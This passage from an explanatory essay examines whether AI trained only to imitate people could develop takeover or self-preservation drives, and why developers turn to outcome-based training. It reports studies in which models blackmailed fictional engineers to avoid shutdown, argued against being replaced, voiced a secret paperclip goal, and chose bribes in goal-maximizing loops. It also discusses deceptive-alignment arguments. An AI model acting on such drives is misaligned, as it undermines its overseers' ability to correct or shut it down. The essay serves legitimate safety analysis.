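5. The part of the system that makes the decisions will realize this and take control.

Cohen and Hutter deny the last two steps. Step 4 is most plausible for long-term goals, and predicting someone's next action is a very short-term goal. Their main reply is to step 5. The decision-making part has only ever affected a computation inside the predictor, and its work ends when the prediction is produced. The simplest model that fits this experience is one in which its actions have no effect on the outside world, so it has no reason to think it could take control of anything.

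Cohen and Hutter argue that understanding the Earth, including the computer that runs the predictor, is not enough for planning, even if predicting people requires that understanding. They say a planner has to compare actions it might take, while an accurate description of the Earth covers only what the computer actually does. The planner would also need a theory of how its other options would change the world, and nothing it has observed supports such a theory.

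In 2023 Yudkowsky argued more briefly that a system that can simulate a person planning must contain an ability to plan, and that this ability will discover that control over people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter accept the first claim and deny the second. A planning routine takes in a goal, a set of possible actions and their effects, and returns a plan. A plan to get computers built by sending emails has no effect until something sends the emails. Inside an imitator, the plan is only a guess about what a person would do.

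The deceptive alignment argument comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Its examples were about reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter rewrote it for imitation:

1. One network that imitates well simply works out what a person would do and outputs that.
2. Another contains a planner with its own goal, which knows that it runs on a computer on Earth and that training will change it if it predicts badly.
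3. This planner predicts well during training in order to keep its goal.
4. After training, it pursues the goal.
5. Both networks predict equally well, so training might produce the second.

Cohen and Hutter deny that the beliefs in step 2 would arise naturally, because a planner can be useful for prediction without believing in a world that continues after the next update. They also deny that the planner in step 3 could protect its goal. Even the deceptive network needs a part that works out what a person would do, and during training the planner's only job is to approve that part's answer. They write, "A rock could do that." Training would tend to replace the planner with a constant yes or reuse its parameters to improve predictions. The planner can't prevent this, because it can only choose whether to approve.

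The reply to step 3 is the stronger of the two, although Cohen and Hutter admit that it depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. The reply to step 2 is weaker for language models, because their training data includes many explanations of how developers train and deploy them. A model has to learn these facts to predict such text. It would still have to start using them to choose its outputs, and training on prediction alone doesn't encourage that.

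Cohen and Hutter answer the other three arguments more briefly. David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn to do things optimally, because that is simpler to describe than doing them as a person would. They reply that nobody in the human data acts optimally in the sense of taking over the world beforehand to be sure of success. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is the AI in a takeover story and continues the plot. They reply that human authors can't write takeover plans that would really work, so an accurate imitator of them wouldn't either. Christiano thought a predictor might give weight to the possibility that intelligent beings had broadcast its data, and so copy errors they had planted for their own ends. Cohen and Hutter think the predictor would favor simpler explanations of the data.

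### Drives copied from people

An accurate imitator will still reproduce human drives such as ambition and the fear of death. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists imitating humans and maximizing reward as the two main ways an AI could come to preserve itself. Marks and colleagues likewise expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment.

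Models can also copy fictional machines. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal, and the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that its later training encouraged this goal, but paperclip-making is a stock example in writing about AI risk.

A drive copied from people can look like a convergent one, which arises because it helps an agent pursue some other goal. Suppose an assistant learns that a better model will replace it tomorrow and finish its project sooner. An assistant that cared only about the project would welcome this, while one that had copied people's fear of death might resist. If the replacement were going to ruin the project, both might resist. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two drives by testing whether a model still resists replacement when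 resisting doesn't help its goal.

Copied drives also have limits. Most people would like more money but wouldn't rob anyone to get it, and many stop trying once they are comfortable. A convergent drive stops only when more resources no longer help or aren't worth what it takes to get them. The two kinds of drive overlap somewhat, because people also seek money and influence as means to other ends, and an imitator will copy that reasoning about as far as people take it. Human norms also don't limit every copied drive, since a model can copy a character that lacks them, such as a murderous computer from a film.

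### Experiments without rewards

Very few experiments have looked for such drives in models that never trained on outcomes. The best controlled is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, who pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that differed only in what they contained about AI. They then described situations to each base model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered it two actions. The bad action would serve many different goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. These are the rates at which the models chose it:

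| Corpus | Questions that the added documents resembled | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the first row is poor evidence that an ordinary base model leans towards such actions. But the differences between the rows are good evidence that text alone can make a model more or less likely to choose them.

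Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios, each with an added instruction either to put finishing the objective first or to be open and accept being overridden. An automatic judge found instrumental behavior, such as avoiding shutdown, in 60% to 66% of the base models' usable answers when they were told to put the objective first, and in about a quarter when they were told to accept being overridden. For versions with further training, the rates were 72% to 82% and 3% to 10%. Base models can therefore produce this behavior without being trained on rewards, and further training mainly made the models better at following whichever instruction they got. The study didn't include a neutral instruction, so its results can't show how often base models behave this way unprompted.

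Imitation can also instill a drive directly. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on example answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving, and the model then did the same in new situations. As a university help desk's assistant, it kept recommending that the university leave it running through an account migration, though the user had repeatedly asked for only a short incident note. It argued its case without refusing or deceiving anyone.

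The most serious behavior appeared in Anthropic's tests, in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether rewards had accidentally encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which left the model to act like an AI in a dramatic story. To test this, they trained a base model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and then on ordinary chat transcripts, with no rewards at either stage. The stories made the model less likely to misbehave, even though they weren't about blackmail. A larger set of stories and documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

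This supports the idea that the drive is copied, though stories might also weaken a drive that came from rewards. None of these models is superhuman, and most of the tests record a model's output in an imagined situation. Recent corpora and chat transcripts may also contain text from models trained on outcomes. A cleaner test would need a large model trained only on people's writing.

### Simulated planners and loops

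Even a predictor without dangerous drives of its own can act like a ruthless planner if it is predicting one. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. This exception matters more as users request harder tasks. If someone requests a proof far beyond any living mathematician, the most likely author may be an advanced AI, and the model then has to predict what kind of AI it would be. Hubinger and colleagues recommend steering models towards predicting trustworthy humans, but they claim this is safe only for tasks at most slightly beyond human ability.

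A reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes the pseudonymous writer janus, who calls GPTs simulators because repeated sampling brings the agents they predict to life. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* recounts janus's anecdotes about characters in a base model's stories who introduce a magic book, declare that its contents will shape the story, and write in it. The model generates each continuation from the preceding text, so the characters' words do shape what follows. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a simulated character can gain some influence over its simulator without any reward.

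Marks and colleagues found a similar influence in a more systematic test. They wrote messages in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, and let the model fill in the result. When heads meant a dice problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across many pairs of tasks, it favored the result that led to the task it preferred, even though it was completing the user's message and not writing its own. Its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%, so this preference came from later training.

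People can also build an agent around a predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes doing this by repeatedly asking the predictor what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, and reporting what happened. This supplies the step that Cohen and Hutter found missing from Yudkowsky's argument, because the agent acts on the predictor's answers, for example by sending emails.

How dangerous the loop is depends on what it asks. For a goal $G$, it can draw an action $a$ from what a person would do, or it can pick the action that makes success most likely:

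$$a \sim P(a \mid \text{a person pursues } G) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a P(G \mid a)$$

Suppose 95% of people who want a certain contract make an honest bid, which wins 40% of the time, and 5% offer a bribe, which wins 70% of the time. The first loop offers a bribe 5% of the time and the second always does. A compromise that samples 20 human-like actions and takes the one most likely to win offers a bribe 64% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 20 is a bribe. All three use the same predictor, which has not been trained on outcomes. The second loop would have convergent drives whenever gaining resources or avoiding shutdown made success more likely.

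### Whether human norms carry over

An imitator that surpasses people by doing what most of them would do, and so avoids their individual mistakes, should keep most of their norms and may follow them more reliably. If 5% of people would cheat at each of 20 points in a task, an imitator that copies a randomly chosen person at each point would finish without cheating only 36% of the time. One that always makes the majority choice would never cheat. But it would also copy faults that most people share, such as flattering a boss or exaggerating on a job application.

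Learning from whoever knows most about a subject is less reassuring. The people who write most about negotiation may be better at it than everyone else but no more honest, and the imitator will pick up their habits along with their skill.

Combining skills is the hardest case, because human norms developed among people with limited abilities. Few people have had to decide whether to read every email in a large company before a negotiation, because reading them all was impossible. A model that combined a fraud investigator's eye for weaknesses with a salesperson's charm and perfect recall would face many choices like this. People also behave well partly because they might get caught. An imitator may learn honesty as a general habit, or it may learn that people are honest when they could be caught and predict less honest behavior when they couldn't be. Both possibilities fit ordinary human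 behavior about equally well, and there are few examples of people with superhuman abilities that would show which is right.

The same uncertainty weakens the penalty that developers often use to keep a model close to its base model while training it on rewards. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty doesn't reliably restrain an advanced agent, even if the base model is an ideal predictor of someone trustworthy. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor gives some probability to many actions, including harmful ones. If it gives a harmful action a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for always taking that action is only $\beta \ln 1000 \approx 6.9\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, and a large enough reward will outweigh it.

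## Why developers may choose outcome-based training even where imitation would do

Suppose an AI trained only by imitation could do everything a company wanted from a superhuman system. The company might still train it on outcomes to make it cheaper to run or to reduce the need for supervision. Intelligence and instrumental drives could then be linked again in practice, even if intelligence doesn't require such drives.

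Companies that sell AI have to beat their competitors even after their systems surpass people, as developers of chess engines do. Byrnes once challenged a critic to name a way, other than reinforcement learning, to build a superhuman player for a new chess variant in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares. Another reader suggested editing the rules in a chess engine from before 2017 and lowering the values of those two pieces, and Byrnes conceded that he had picked a bad example. Such engines were already far better than people, but the developers of one of them, Stockfish, still added a neural network in 2020 to compete with other engines.

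### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once argued that advanced AI could remain a tool. He said that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but the tool displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries the action out. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) quotes this proposal and argues that the market will undermine it, because people who ask for directions really want to be at their destination.

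Part of the argument is about speed. If a person does a share $h$ of the work, measured by time, and a computer does the rest $f$ times as fast as before, the whole process becomes

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/f}$$

times as fast. When the person's share is one half, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people and programs play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly chose among moves that programs suggested, and from about 2007 teams increasingly lost through human mistakes, including misclicks.

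Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study or which experiment to run learns faster than one that takes what it is given. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument also leaves out cost. A very large predictor with a simple agent built around it might be better value than a large network trained to act from the start.

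Even a tool that only recommends plans may encourage its user to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the tool itself is one of its user's most powerful resources. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act.

These arguments predict demand for agents, but not necessarily for outcome-based training, since developers can build an agent by repeatedly acting on an imitator's predictions. Companies would also have to find that agents trained on outcomes are worth more. Gwern gives the example of YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to using REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. Prediction could already recommend videos, but YouTube evidently expected training on rewards to work better.

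Byrnes expects people to keep trying until they build an AI that can found and run companies on its own. A critic suggested first building an assistant for chief executives and using it to gather records that an automated executive could learn from. Byrnes doubts that the records would be enough, because founders can't write down every thought. Even if they were enough, collecting them would take time, and a competitor could meanwhile start rewarding its model for profit.

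### What a higher success rate is worth

A base model may solve as many problems as its trained version when both get many attempts, but each attempt costs money. Suppose the base model solves a certain kind of task in 1 of 50 attempts and the trained version in 1 of 2. These rates are realistic. Barber and Denain, who got information from 18 people in the industry around the start of 2026, report that developers want tasks a model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and may drop a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

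If an attempt costs $a$, checking it costs $c$ and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of a solved task is

$$\frac{a+c}{p}$$

The table assumes that an attempt costs \$1, except in the last column, where the trained model writes 30 times as much and an attempt costs \$30:

| Way of checking | Base model | Trained model | Trained model with long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, \$0.10 | \$55.00 | \$2.20 | \$60.20 |
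| By an expert, \$20 | \$1,050 | \$42 | \$100 |

The last column accounts for longer answers. Toby Ord points out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models but wrote chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. With answers that long and a cheap automatic check, the base model is slightly cheaper. When an expert checks the answers, the trained model still costs less than a tenth as much, because the expert reads 2 attempts instead of 50. Epoch AI replied to Ord that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so long answers may not stay expensive.

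When answers are short and checked automatically, training saves \$52.80 per solved task. A \$100 million training run would pay for itself after about 1.9 million solved tasks, which is not many for a widely used model.

The difference grows if the checker makes mistakes. If it accepts every right answer and also 1% of the wrong ones, a third of the base model's accepted answers will be wrong, compared with 1% of the trained model's. Repeated attempts also work only when failures are easy to discard. A programmer can delete 49 bad programs, but a sales agent can't send a customer 50 emails to find out which works best.

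Developers who want models to do long jobs unattended have a reason to raise success rates well above 50%, because failures add up when nobody checks the work between tasks. A model that succeeds at each task half the time would complete ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries. Better human examples or better sampling could provide some of the added reliability, but once those stop helping, training on outcomes is the obvious next step.

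### What developers have paid for

The computing power used for outcome-based training has grown quickly, though the figures are patchy. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used more computing power for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

Developers also need environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Barber and Denain give prices of around \$20,000 for a copy of a website and \$300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. A single task usually costs \$200 to \$2,000. They cite an estimate that training uses about \$2,400 of computing power per task, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

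Estimates of the total differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over \$1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. It projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026, which would still leave the total well below \$1 billion. Both figures are small compared with the roughly \$19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development.

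Suppliers' revenue is a less direct measure. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026) reports that Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, took in \$614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. In July, Mercor bought a company that builds environments. But much of Mercor's revenue comes from supplying people who judge answers, which isn't the same as rewarding results. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes demand in China moving towards tasks, environments and automatic checks, but also reports that a single record of a user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, so developers are still paying for examples to imitate.

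The tasks are better evidence of what customers want. The people Barber and Denain interviewed expected the most growth in coding and routine office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. They saw longer tasks as the next step. The training environments for this work reward checkable results in a simulated office. Spending on them is therefore good evidence that developers choose outcome-based training, but weak evidence that they have begun to reward models for real profits.

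### Reasons to hold back

Some of the harm falls on developers themselves. A programming agent that passes its tests by looking up the finished code is a bad product, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such cheating as the most important quality in a training environment. This gives developers a reason to write better graders rather than give up rewards. That incentive is strongest for cheating that customers or developers notice.

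Learning from results is also inefficient. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take a million tokens and end in a pass or a fail. Each attempt at such a task provides at most one bit of information, or roughly a millionth as much per unit of computing power as pretraining does. Longer tasks make this worse, so the most worrying rewards, such as a year's profit, are among those that take the most computing power to learn from. Developers may therefore prefer examples or partial rewards for as long as those work.

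Accidents can slow developers down too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that could solve difficult open-ended problems, but whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access, evidently because it thought the model was worth fixing.

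Liability could change the calculation more. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, so a developer could respond by containing its agents better instead of training them differently. If one task in a million caused \$10 million of damage, full liability would add an average of \$10 to the cost of each task, which is less than the \$52.80 that training saved in the earlier example. No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so liability discourages small harms better than extreme ones.

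Non-agentic systems would be an alternative to agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed one called Scientist AI. One part of it would generate theories that explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could help researchers, or it could check an agent's proposed actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it, but in 2026 it was still a plan, so companies couldn't buy it instead of an agent. It may sell best as a check on agents, because then it wouldn't have to compete with them. That use would make agents safer without reducing demand for them, and could even increase demand.

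### How a cap on pretraining loss could backfire

Regulation could also push developers towards outcome-based training by accident. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

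A developer divides its budget between pretraining and later training. A cap on loss would remove much of the benefit of better pretraining but leave the benefit of reinforcement learning unchanged, so computing power and researchers would tend to move to reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned about this shift in Anthropic's reply, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him as saying it "may be a more dangerous path". According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

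A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its o3, although o3 is the more capable model. A company that wanted o3's abilities under such a cap would have had to train heavily on reasoning, as OpenAI did.

How far this could go depends on how good today's base models already are. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably then build even smarter systems despite the cap. But a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on tasks it always fails, so a fixed base model might eventually limit further progress. Ivanov infers from his fixed-perplexity estimate that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

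Larsen and colleagues still favor the cap, because it would gain time and developers could then add limits on later training. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could include such limits, and he names advances outside pretraining as one of the proposal's difficulties. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring the finished model would remove reinforcement learning's special advantage but would not favor imitation.

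### What a rule would have to cover

A rule aimed directly at outcome-based training would have to define it, and a definition that covered only reinforcement learning algorithms would be easy to avoid. A developer could let a model attempt thousands of tasks, label each attempt with its result, train on all of them with the ordinary next-token loss, and then ask the model for an attempt labeled as successful. Gwern mentions Decision Transformer, which learns in roughly this way. Training only on successful attempts would also avoid the rule, and Barber and Denain report that companies trailing the leaders tend to prefer this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. A company could also train a model to imitate the outputs of someone else's outcome-trained model, which would require no graders of its own.

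The rule would therefore have to track whether information about results reaches a model, instead of naming algorithms. For each set of training data, developers could record who or what selected it and how long after the model's actions. If the data came from another model, they would include that model's record too. The rule couldn't keep all such information out of models, because ordinary web text now includes the work of outcome-trained systems, so it could cover only data that a developer had deliberately selected or copied.

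Someone outside the company would have to check the records. An auditor can inspect the code and graders that make up an environment, and environments from outside suppliers also leave contracts and invoices. But more developers are building their own, and a grader can be as simple as a language model with a page of instructions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates computing power, and says the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Computing records alone wouldn't be enough, because generating attempts for training looks much like ordinary use of a model.

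A cap on loss would also need auditors. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read pretraining code and datasets, and a third party to settle disputes. The auditors might also give a model extra training to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. Even honest measurements would need adjustment, because developers split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' loss per token and would make them appear closer to a limit.

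A narrower rule might be easier to enforce. It could forbid selecting or rewarding models for real profits or influence over people across long periods, while allowing rewards for checked answers in closed environments. An auditor can tell whether a reward depends on a bank balance much more easily than whether a dataset contains any information about what worked. Companies would lose little of the training they are known to pay for now. But the rule would forbid the most direct way to train the autonomous company founder that Byrnes expects people to want most, so the incentive to break it could be very strong. One violation could also lead to others, because other developers could train models to imitate the resulting model's outputs. To comply, they would need to know where those outputs came from.
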